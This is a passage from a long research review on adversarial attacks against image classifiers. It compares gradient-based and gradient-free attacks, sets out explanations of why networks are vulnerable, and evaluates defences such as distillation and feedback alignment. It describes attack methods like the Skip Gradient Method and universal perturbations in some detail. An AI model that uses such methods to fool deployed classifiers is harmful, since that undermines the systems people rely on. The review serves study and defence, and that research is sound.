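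Uesato and colleagues found the same on their own adversarially trained network, which scored 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. The two attacks fooled it on largely the same pictures, and only 0.2% of the pictures fooled it under SPSA but not under PGD. The gradient therefore mostly saves time, by the test set out for the search claim. It saves a lot of time on a robust network, where 100 steps of PGD take 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while a label-only attacker may use tens of thousands of queries.

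A black-box attack may fail just because its search method is poor. HSJA and SignOPT, in the last two rows of the table, also work from labels alone, and they looked weak here partly because their designers built them for a different measure of distance. Someone who saw only those two results would have concluded that attackers need the gradient.

Occasionally the attacker does better without the gradient. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the best known white-box attack had left 93.33% robust accuracy, and Square Attack lowered it to 92.58%. This took 50 separate runs per picture with up to 20,000 queries each. (Chen and Gu found much bigger gaps, up to 28 points between PGD and RayS, on networks whose gradients were misleading.)

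These comparisons date from 2018 to 2020, and robust networks have improved considerably since then. But AutoAttack still includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so anyone who tests a new defence with AutoAttack also tests it against a gradient-free attack.

The defender may need gradients more than the attacker does. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones, so adversarial training as currently practised wouldn't be feasible for a network without usable gradients.

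### Gradients from another network

A transfer attacker uses an exact gradient, but from a substitute network. This needs no queries to the target if a suitable substitute is already available, but it is the least reliable of these methods because success depends on how similar the two networks are. Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that cleans pictures with a second network before classifying them, and that had won a 2017 competition against attackers who had no access to it. The defence kept 75% accuracy on adversarial pictures made using the undefended classifier, but PGD on the complete system, including the cleaning network, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

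Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, showed that transfer works much better if the attacker deliberately computes the substitute's gradient wrongly. Their method applies to networks with skip connections, such as ResNets. In such a network, each block adds a correction f(z) to its input z and passes on the sum, z + f(z). The derivative of a block is therefore 1 + f′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and f′ from the layers that compute the correction. For two blocks in a row, the chain rule gives

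(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′) = 1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₂′f₁′

The gradient is thus a sum over all the backward paths through the network. In their Skip Gradient Method, Wu and colleagues multiplied every f′ by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the path through both skip connections keeps its full weight, the two mixed paths get half, and the path through both sets of layers gets a quarter. The forward pass stays the same. The attacker then runs PGD as usual with the altered gradient.

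They attacked eight source networks with ten steps of PGD and submitted the pictures to Inception v3. The budget was 16 brightness steps, twice the usual one for CIFAR. These are some of the shares of pictures on which the target failed:

| Source network | Exact gradient | Altered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
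| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

The altered signal did better for all eight. Wu and colleagues also observed that, within a family of networks, those with more skip connections produced more transferable attacks. This is weaker evidence about skip connections themselves, because the networks also differ in depth. With the exact gradient, the ResNets showed hardly any trend until the deepest one. A follow-up paper, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), again argues that the gradients through skip connections carry more of the information that transfers.

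The exact gradient is the direction in which the source network's loss rises fastest for very small steps, but it may not be the best direction for fooling a different network. Plausibly, the paths through many layers reflect peculiarities of the source network, while the skip paths reflect features that other networks also use. So a successful attack doesn't need the exact gradient, which isn't always the best guide, but this attack still depends on an altered form of it.

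A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that changes a network's answer on most pictures (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016). Once an attacker has the pattern, fooling the network on a new picture requires neither the gradient at that picture nor any queries. The algorithm for finding the pattern builds on DeepFool, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021). It goes through a set of pictures, pushes each one out of its class and adds up the pushes, bringing the total back within the budget whenever it goes over. With 2,000 pictures, the result fools ImageNet networks about half the time. The best patterns reach 93%, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), and one computed for the network VGG-16 still worked at least 56% of the time on each of five others.

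### Do these attacks use the gradient implicitly?

Aboutalebi and colleagues can answer much of this, because they wrote that attacks "implicitly tap into" the gradient flow, and an attacker can benefit from the gradient without running a backward pass.

NES and SPSA do rely on the gradient. With enough queries, their estimates approach it, and PGD uses those estimates to perturb the input. Transfer attacks can also fairly be said to rely on gradients, since they use the exact gradient of a network that resembles the target. So can universal perturbations, which combine gradients from many pictures.

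Square Attack is a harder case because its changes aren't tiny. If they were, keeping only those that help would amount to keeping those that agree with the gradient. But a square often moves its pixels from one limit of the budget to the other, and over that distance the gradient at the starting point may predict little. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved only that a slower version of their attack, which gives every pixel its own sign, ends up where the gradient is close to zero, as gradient descent would. The proof also assumes a smooth function and no budget.

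The reply has a more basic problem. The gradient is the slope of the loss, so any procedure that raises the loss will tend to move the input partly in the gradient's direction. If that counts as implicit use, the hypothesis is only that attackers look for inputs on which the network does badly. That is true of every attack by definition, so no experiment could count against it.

RayS doesn't use the loss at all. The reply still has some force here, because Chen and Gu chose their restricted set of directions partly on the evidence that PGD's solutions mostly lie in it, so gradient attacks on other networks helped shape the method. But the attacker gets only the target's answers, which the network has too. Unlike the network, the attacker can also try hundreds of versions of one picture and compare the results. A network might still benefit from using its own gradient, so this doesn't refute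 the missing-information claim, but it does undercut the argument that led to it, that attackers succeed because they have a gradient the network lacks.

Errors under random noise are the hardest to explain by the gradient, since nobody has chosen the direction. Noise is usually a very poor attack. Brendel and colleagues remark that moving in a random direction until the label changes requires perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of ordinary attacks, as the coin-flip arithmetic would suggest. But that arithmetic assumes an independent sign for every pixel, and noise with some structure can do far more damage. Square Attack needed a median of one query against a VGG-type ImageNet network. Its initial random stripes, limited to changes of about 13 brightness steps, fooled the network on at least half of the pictures it had classified correctly.

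Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they had noticed that convolutional networks, as a type, are especially sensitive to them. The attack picks the sign of each stripe at random. Stripes may well lie along directions in which such networks are steep, but in that case the steepness claim explains why they work, rather than the search claim.

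## Why are there small harmful changes for a gradient to find?

A gradient helps an attacker only if there is a harmful change within the budget. Researchers have proposed several reasons why there nearly always is one, and the gradient plays a different role in each. A large gradient could make a network vulnerable, or it could be a symptom of something else, such as the patterns the network relies on. The gradient could also merely point towards errors that would exist whatever its size.

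### Linearity

Early explanations blamed overfitting and the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite. An image file with 8 bits per value can't record differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every value changes by less than that. A linear classifier reacts anyway, because the small changes add up, as in the example with 3,072 inputs. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step changes the score by

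ε · m · n

A linear classifier with enough inputs therefore has adversarial examples, and nothing about its boundary has to be complicated.

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that deep networks are also close enough to linear for one step along the signs of the gradient to fool them. Designers favor nearly linear components such as ReLU because they make training easier. They even tune sigmoid networks, whose units level off for large inputs, to stay mostly in the nearly linear middle range. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the hypothesis on MNIST digits with a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. The error was 99.9% for a classifier with no hidden layers and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. This budget is far larger than 8/255, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered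 digits.

This is good evidence that the loss keeps rising in roughly the same direction across the budget, so an attacker can rely on the gradient to find that direction. But linearity alone can't make a network vulnerable, because a linear function with small enough weights is safe. Vulnerability depends on how steep the score is compared with its distance from zero. In logistic regression, for example, doubling the weights and the offset doubles both the score and the change an attacker can make to it, so the same pictures stay safe.

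Linearity also explains little about why some networks resist a single step and still fail under PGD. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites another objection, from Tanay and Griffin (2016). They argue that the boundary between classes tilts, so that it passes close to the pictures along directions in which the pictures hardly vary.

### More inputs, larger gradients

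The expression εmn suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that this doesn't account for how developers choose the weights.

Take one unit with d inputs, each of typical size 1, and let its weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s². The output then has variance d·s². Deep networks train badly if signals grow or shrink from layer to layer, so developers set s² to 1/d, which keeps the output at a typical size of 1. With normally distributed weights, the average size of a weight is about 0.8/√d. The weights are also the unit's input gradient, so the summed size of that gradient is

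Σᵢ |wᵢ| ≈ d · 0.8/√d = 0.8 · √d

An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.03 can move the output by about 0.24 with 100 inputs, 2.4 with 10,000 and 24 with a million, while the output without the attack stays at about 1. To stop this growth, the weights would have to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, but then the output for ordinary pictures would shrink too, and in a deep network the signal would die out.

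Extra layers make surprisingly little difference. Suppose there is a hidden layer of h ReLU units, so that h paths lead from each pixel to a logit. The usual starting weights for ReLU networks have variance 2/d in the first layer and 2/h in the second, and about half of the units are on. The cross terms between paths average out to zero, so the expected square of one gradient entry is

h · (2/d) · ½ · (2/h) = 2/d

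The width h cancels, and the same happens with more layers and with convolutions. Only the number of inputs is left.

The derivation assumes that the weights have mean zero, the right variance and no correlation with one another, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. These assumptions are sound before training but not after it. The theorems also leave out networks with skip connections. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The summed gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same. The attacks could change each pixel by only 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one brightness step,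 and an argument from slopes works best for such small changes. Training against PGD weakened the growth and eventually stopped it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

In this account, the gradient's size directly causes the harm, since to a first approximation an attack raises the loss by ε times the summed sizes of the gradient's entries. Whether the number of pixels causes the harm is more disputed. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. It argues that classifiers are exactly as hard to fool on the enlarged digits as on the originals, once the attack's budget is scaled to match.

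The two results are compatible. A classifier could average each block and treat the averages as the original picture, which amounts to splitting each weight w into b² copies of size w/b². This keeps the summed size of the weights the same, so a robust solution exists. Ordinary networks don't start there, because the usual random starting weights give each copy a size of about w/b, which makes the sum b times as large. With enough training against PGD, the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues behaved as if they had first shrunk the pictures to their original size.

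Later experiments mostly confirm the trend but don't settle its cause. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness generally falls as pictures get larger, but also falls when they become very small, for every tested attack except CW. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) attributes the trend to the gap between the number of pixels and the number of independent ways the pictures vary (their intrinsic dimension). Padding the pictures with grey pixels widens that gap and makes networks more vulnerable, as does raising the resolution of photographs of dogs and churches, which hardly changes their intrinsic dimension.

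In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the mean squared change made by an attack on one data set fell about 15-fold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels per side. The number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the calculation above would predict a 39-fold fall. The paper leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

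### Networks that nobody has trained

The calculation of gradient size applies best to a network before training, which suggests that adversarial examples might already exist at that stage. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that they do for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost any choice of random weights, following the gradient in small steps flips the network's answer within a distance of roughly 1/√d times the picture's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for any fixed picture that isn't all zeros, so the data can't be the cause.

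Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for random networks with a single hidden layer, including very wide ones. In their model, the sign of the output f(x) decides the class, and a picture has d values of typical size 1, so its length is √d. The output is typically about 1 in size, since the random contributions of the hidden units largely cancel. The gradient's length is also roughly constant, because it has d entries of size about 1/√d. For smooth activation functions, the gradient changes at a rate of only about 1/√d with distance from the picture.

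The function's value is therefore about 1 above or below zero, its slope is about 1, and it is almost straight over distances much shorter than √d, so a step of constant length in the right direction must take it across zero. A picture with 10,000 inputs has length 100, so a step of a few units changes it by a few per cent. Bubeck and colleagues regarded their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis. For ReLU networks, they could replace the gradient with one fixed direction that works for every input, a theoretical counterpart of the universal perturbation.

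*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to fully connected networks with more layers. It also notes that geometric arguments about high-dimensional spaces can explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why a method as simple as FGSM finds them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step also works on random convolutional networks with a constant number of layers. Their proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but they expect the result to hold for ReLU too. The required change is about as small as it could be, because even a random linear classifier needs a change of that order.

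These theorems count against the missing-information claim because they concern untrained networks, whose vulnerability can't come from information that was missing in training. But untrained networks are a limited model of real classifiers. Their answers are meaningless, so flipping one doesn't cause a mistake in the usual sense. Training also pushes scores away from the boundary and could in principle remove the weakness altogether.

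Some evidence suggests that ordinary training leaves much of it in place. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, on pictures scaled to a length of 28. For most pictures, a change with a length of a few units was enough to change the network's answer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, gradients shrink on training pictures but grow on test pictures, and that the gap widens with √d. They suggested that a network may return to something like its initial behaviour away from the training pictures.

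### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

The dimension and random-network accounts attribute these changes to the network, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute much of the problem to the data. They define a feature as any number computed from a picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change within the budget. They proposed that pictures contain many useful but non-robust features, which people can't see but a classifier uses because they help it classify correctly.

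To test this, they built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, and pick a class, say cat.
2. Change the picture slightly, so that an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network only on such pictures, and test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

They did the same on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

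| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because a network that relied on visible features would score close to zero there. If every dog in the training set were labelled "cat", for example, such a network would call real dogs cats. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the patterns that the attack added.

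Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model with normally distributed data. A version with two inputs shows where a steep gradient can come from. Let the first input average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Let the second average +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The most accurate classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 400. It is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% using the first input alone. But the weighted sum is typically only 5 above or below zero, and an attacker who can move each input by 0.03 can change it by 12 through the second input.

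The gradient is steep in this example because the second input is informative, so the steepness the attacker exploits also results from classifying accurately. The example also matches Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, because the attack moves the input in a direction in which the data hardly vary.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built pictures that mainly contain the features an adversarially trained network uses. They started from unrelated pictures and adjusted them until that network's last internal layer responded as it did to the originals. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy and substantial robustness. This seems to count against the missing-information claim, since the new network never received a gradient or an attacked picture. But the pictures came from a network trained on attacks, so some of what that network learned from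 gradients may have reached the new one indirectly.

The mislabelled-picture experiment drew objections. Goh found that visible features leaking into the set with random labels could account for a small amount of accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and teach a new network nothing useful. Fragile features are therefore only one source of adversarial examples, which Ilyas and colleagues accept. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for examples like Nakkiran's, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

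### Features that share the same neurons

In several papers since 2025, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with m neurons can represent a feature as a direction in an m-dimensional space, and networks often store more than m features this way, which is called superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so the features interfere.

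Three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, are enough to show the effect. If their strengths are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the network's reading of the first one is

a₁ − 0.5·a₂ − 0.5·a₃

Few features are active in an ordinary picture, so the errors stay small. But an attacker can raise a₁ by ε and lower the other two by ε, which raises the reading by 2ε, compared with ε if there were no interference. Interference has changed the gradient from (1, 0, 0) to (1, −0.5, −0.5), and with hundreds of features the extra entries can add up to much more.

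Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a small artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any attack. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time if the networks had arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time if the data had forced them to arrange their features the same way.

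They also found that PGD's changes closely matched a direction they had derived from the interference, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is unsurprising because the toy network is linear and the derived direction is the input gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD would follow anyway.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and checked whether interference between classes predicted which other logits an attack disturbed. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16 and accuracy was 89.3%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

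Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause. In their toy networks, which squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition mostly meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and only indirectly. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activity into separate features, reconstructed the activity of more robust networks better, which is a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so nobody has yet shown that it causes vulnerability in one. They also suggest that the attacks in the experiment with mislabelled pictures activate mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another,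 and that a new network can learn from those mixtures.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead argues that the set of pictures a network assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the set people would assign to it, and that robustness requires reducing that number. A set that extends in so many directions could plausibly come close to almost any picture. The gradient would then mostly point toward the nearest part of the set.

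### Steepness and missing information

The work on input dimension and random networks supports the steepness claim most directly, because there the size of the gradient relative to the score determines how far a picture has to move. Linearity also supports it, but only if the weights are large enough. Fragile features and interference support it less directly, by explaining why an accurate network, or one with limited capacity, would have steep gradients. They also suggest that flattening the gradient would reduce accuracy if the steep directions carry real information, and reduce capacity if features have to stop sharing neurons. The account based on the dimensions of a class doesn't depend on steepness.

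None of these explanations depends on the network lacking access to its own gradient. In the random-network theorems and the scaling with input size, the vulnerability comes from how developers set the initial weights. If fragile features are responsible, the network already uses the relevant information, but ordinary training doesn't favor the features that people see. If interference is responsible, supplying the gradient as an extra input doesn't by itself give the later layers more room to represent features.

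The missing-information claim therefore isn't needed to explain where vulnerability comes from, but it could still be right about a remedy. A network might use its own gradient to compensate for a weakness that has another cause, just as adversarial training reduces how much vulnerability grows with input size without changing the number of pixels.

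## Do attacks use the same gradient that a network learns from?

Aboutalebi and colleagues thought that networks are vulnerable because they never receive the gradient that attackers use. A year earlier, Katzir and Elovici (2019) had argued nearly the opposite in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*. They concluded that targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, use the same gradient that the network learns from, so a network that blocked them would lose its ability to learn. If that is right, no defence that leaves a network trainable can stop targeted attacks, including a self-gradient network.

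### Defensive distillation

Katzir and Elovici reached this conclusion by studying defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner had broken. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature pulls the probabilities closer together. Carlini and Wagner describe the procedure, which goes as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 30.
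2. Run it on the training pictures and record the probabilities it gives each class.
3. Train a second network of the same design, also at the high temperature, with these probabilities in place of the labels.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Lowering the temperature at the end makes the network's probabilities far more extreme. Suppose there are two classes and the network has learned to give the correct one a probability of 0.99. This requires a gap between the logits of 4.6 at temperature 1, but 138 at temperature 30. If the temperature then drops to 1, the gap of 138 gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The smallest positive value that the 32-bit numbers normally used in networks can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero.

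The first network in distillation turned out to be unnecessary. Katzir and Elovici trained a single network at a high temperature, used it at temperature 1, and found it as accurate and as resistant to attacks as a distilled network on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Zero for the true class, minus one for the target

The derivative of the loss at a logit is pᵢ − yᵢ. An untargeted attacker sets y to the true class and tries to raise the loss. In a distilled network, the true class has a probability close to 1, so the derivative approaches 1 − 1 = 0 at its logit and 0 − 0 = 0 at every other logit. The gradient that the backward pass computes for the picture therefore also approaches 0.

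A targeted attacker sets y to the chosen wrong class and tries to lower the loss. Distillation makes the attacker's gradient signal as strong as it can be, by pushing the derivative toward 0 − 1 = −1 at that class's logit and toward 1 at the true class's logit.

Katzir and Elovici tested this on two randomly chosen classes of MNIST digits, with a small convolutional network distilled at T = 30. Its logits were roughly 15 times as large as those of an ordinary network. The fast gradient sign method and its many-step version failed on most pictures. The targeted forms of both attacks succeeded, as did the CW attack. The targeted attack JSMA failed because it also needs the gradient for the true class, which distillation has erased.

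The difference surprised them, because with two classes a picture that leaves one class must land in the other. The formulas bear out their first intuition. If class 1 is correct, the two attackers move the picture along

untargeted: p₂ · (∂z₂/∂x − ∂z₁/∂x)

targeted: p₁ · (∂z₂/∂x − ∂z₁/∂x)

The direction is the same and only the factor in front differs. The factor doesn't affect a sign step unless it has been rounded to zero, which distillation causes. So Katzir and Elovici overstate their result when they say they have proved distillation highly effective against untargeted attacks. As Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker who wants any error can run a targeted attack toward each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input.

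### Does blocking the attack stop the learning?

Katzir and Elovici also argue that, because the order of the classes in a network's output is arbitrary, computing the loss for a wrong class resembles renumbering the classes and starting to retrain. Training needs a large gradient wherever the error is large, and they conclude that an attacker can always use that same gradient.

They are right about the logits, where training and attack start from the same signal, p − y. But the two paths end differently. Suppose the backward pass has brought a derivative δ to the output of the first layer, W₁x + b₁. Then

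weight gradient: ∂L/∂W₁ = δ · xᵀ

input gradient: ∂L/∂x = W₁ᵀ · δ

Both gradients use δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to a unit's output, but training multiplies it by the unit's inputs and the attack multiplies it by the weights. For a single linear unit with 3,072 inputs of 0.5, weights of 0.001, no bias and δ = 1, the derivative is 0.5 for each weight but only 0.001 for each input. Moving every input by 8/255 in the direction of its derivative's sign changes the unit's output by about 0.1, from a starting value of about 1.5.

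Logistic regression is an even clearer counterexample. If all its weights start at zero, its input gradient also starts at zero for every picture and target class, yet it learns without difficulty.

A trained classifier can't have a zero input gradient everywhere, since its scores have to differ between cats and dogs. But it can spread that difference over the whole distance between a cat picture and a dog picture, which is usually much larger than the change an attacker is allowed to make. The derivation by Katzir and Elovici covers only the softmax and the loss. As they note, it holds for any architecture, so it doesn't limit how small ∂z/∂x can be.

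A deployed network also doesn't need to keep learning. Katzir and Elovici accept this and suggest training a network first, then obstructing its learning without harming its accuracy. This is unlikely to help much, because it would only mask the gradient. They cite an experiment in which an attack using a substitute network defeated distillation.

Adversarial training is the best practical test of the claim, particularly the "free" version by Shafahi and colleagues, which uses the same backward pass to update the network and to compute the attack. The network still becomes harder to attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 has 40.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025)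 reports 79.81% accuracy on unaltered images and 42.43% under AutoAttack for another fast form of adversarial training.

These networks learn, and their input gradients are far smaller than those of ordinary networks. But they still fail on more than half of the pictures under attack and lose some accuracy on unaltered ones. These results are consistent with the weaker claim that robustness makes learning harder.

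### Learning from the wrong gradient

If attacks depended on the signal a network learned from, a network trained on some other signal might resist them. Feedback alignment is the simplest way to try this. Backpropagation computes the error at one layer from the error at the next by using the transposed weights:

δₗ = φ′ · Wₗ₊₁ᵀ · δₗ₊₁

Here φ′ is the derivative of the layer's non-linear function. Feedback alignment replaces Wₗ₊₁ᵀ with a fixed random matrix Bₗ₊₁, and the network still learns. The usual explanation is that the forward weights gradually align with the random ones, so that the false error signal comes to point in roughly the same direction as the true one. However, Chu and Bacho (2023) found in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* that networks can perform poorly even when this alignment is high.

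A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the error from the last layer directly to each earlier layer through random matrices. *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) showed that networks trained this way can fit the training sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so networks can learn without exact gradients.

An attacker can still get the true input gradient, though, because a network trained this way classifies pictures with its forward weights W and doesn't use B. Anyone who has W can compute that gradient with ordinary backpropagation, so a fair white-box test has to use it.

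In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, Akrout (2019) attacked a small network using the false gradient, computed through B. He reported 98% accuracy on MNIST under attack, compared with 0.03% for a network trained by backpropagation. Accuracy stayed around 97% for budgets up to 1, which on the usual scale is the full range from black to white. This can't be real robustness, because an attacker with a budget of 1 can replace a 3 with an 8, and any accurate classifier will then classify the image as an 8.

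Akrout's own transfer test supports the same conclusion, since adversarial examples made on the backpropagation network fooled the network trained with feedback alignment. On CIFAR-10, even attacks that used false gradients lowered the feedback alignment network's accuracy, though more slowly than attacks on the backpropagation network did.

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021), in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, repeated the comparison with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD and similar attacks hardly fell for feedback alignment and its direct variant, but their discussion suggests that these attacks again used the noisy feedback gradients. Against Square Attack, which needs no gradient, the alternative training methods brought no improvement. (They did help somewhat against an attack that changes a few pixels without limit.)

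They also tested methods whose feedback matrices keep the signs of the forward weights. These networks learned almost as well as with backpropagation, with about 10% to 11% error on unaltered pictures, but the white-box attacks worked on them. This supports Katzir and Elovici's view, since feedback good enough to train these networks well was also good enough to attack them. Feedback alignment and its direct variant had errors of 30% to 46%. On ImageNet, their errors were 85% and 82%, compared with 30% for backpropagation.

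### Hiding part of the network

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, made the true gradient physically hard to obtain. They inserted an optical device after the convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network. The device turns its inputs into zeros and ones, then scatters light to multiply them by a large random matrix whose entries nobody knows. Backpropagation can't pass through an unknown matrix, so they trained the layers before the device with a synthetic gradient, a random projection of the final error.

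Accuracy under PGD was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than for an ordinary VGG-16, but the attacker didn't know the device's random weights. One attack bypassed the device and used random feedback. The other used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a step that has no useful derivative with a similar smooth one. The replacement had different random weights from the real device, so it was a poor substitute. An attacker with access to the hardware could recover a weight matrix of about 10,000 by 100,000 entries in 72 minutes with 32% error, or in 19 hours with 8% error.

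Their attacks without gradients are more informative. The strongest of these fooled the ordinary network on every CIFAR-10 picture within 15,000 queries, and the defended network on 70% of them. When Cappelli and colleagues tested the parts of the defense separately, training with synthetic gradients gave no protection against attacks that estimate the gradient. The gain came from the conversion to zeros and ones and the random matrix. The training alone did help against transfer attacks, but those attacks came from a network trained with backpropagation. An attacker who trained the substitute the same way as the target might do better.

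In a follow-up paper, *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) added the optical layer to nine networks that were already robust and reported gains against four attacks. They also tried to recover the hidden matrix before attacking, and the defence still helped. They credit both the hidden parameters and the training method.

### Equilibrium propagation

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) has the fairest test of a different learning rule, because the attackers had exact gradients. The network has connections in both directions between neighbouring layers, and it answers by updating its units repeatedly until they settle. In training, the network settles once on its own, again with its output nudged slightly towards the correct label, and a third time with its output nudged away from the label. The difference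 between the two nudged states determines how each weight changes, and each layer needs no information from beyond its neighbours.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack:

| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 67% | 38% | 15% | 7% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 64% | 51% | 27% | 6% |
| Adversarial training | 56% | 57% | 51% | 26% |

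Equilibrium propagation helps against very small changes, but the advantage is gone at the standard budget of 8/255. At that budget on CIFAR-10, the paper reports 15% accuracy for equilibrium propagation, 5% for backpropagation and 36% for adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figures for equilibrium propagation are somewhat suspect, because the same row of numbers appears under a different attack with a different distance measure. The CIFAR-100 figures are rough too, because adversarial training scores slightly higher at 1/255 than with no attack, which shouldn't happen on the same pictures.

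Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain, because the full AutoAttack battery, which includes gradient attacks, did much more damage than the gradient-free Square Attack alone, which left the network at 24% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. But the learning rule may not explain the gain either. The comparison network lacked feedback connections and settling, both of which Mansingh and colleagues expected to help. Their networks had only four convolutional layers, and they report that the method is slow on ordinary hardware, so they left ImageNet for later work.

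Predictive coding, another rule that relies on local errors, also has a reputation for robustness. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) lists this as a benefit, but Mansingh and colleagues warn that some predictive coding networks were tested over too few time steps, so the results could be misleading.

More recent work suggests that the architecture can matter more than the learning rule. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a network from simulated oscillators that pull their neighbours into step. They trained it by backpropagation, without attacked pictures, and reported 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 under attacks of size 8/255. The oscillators start in random states, so the tests used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. The oscillators alone gave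 64.98% on CIFAR-10, and a first stage of training without labels added the rest. An ordinary ResNet given the same first stage had almost no robustness.

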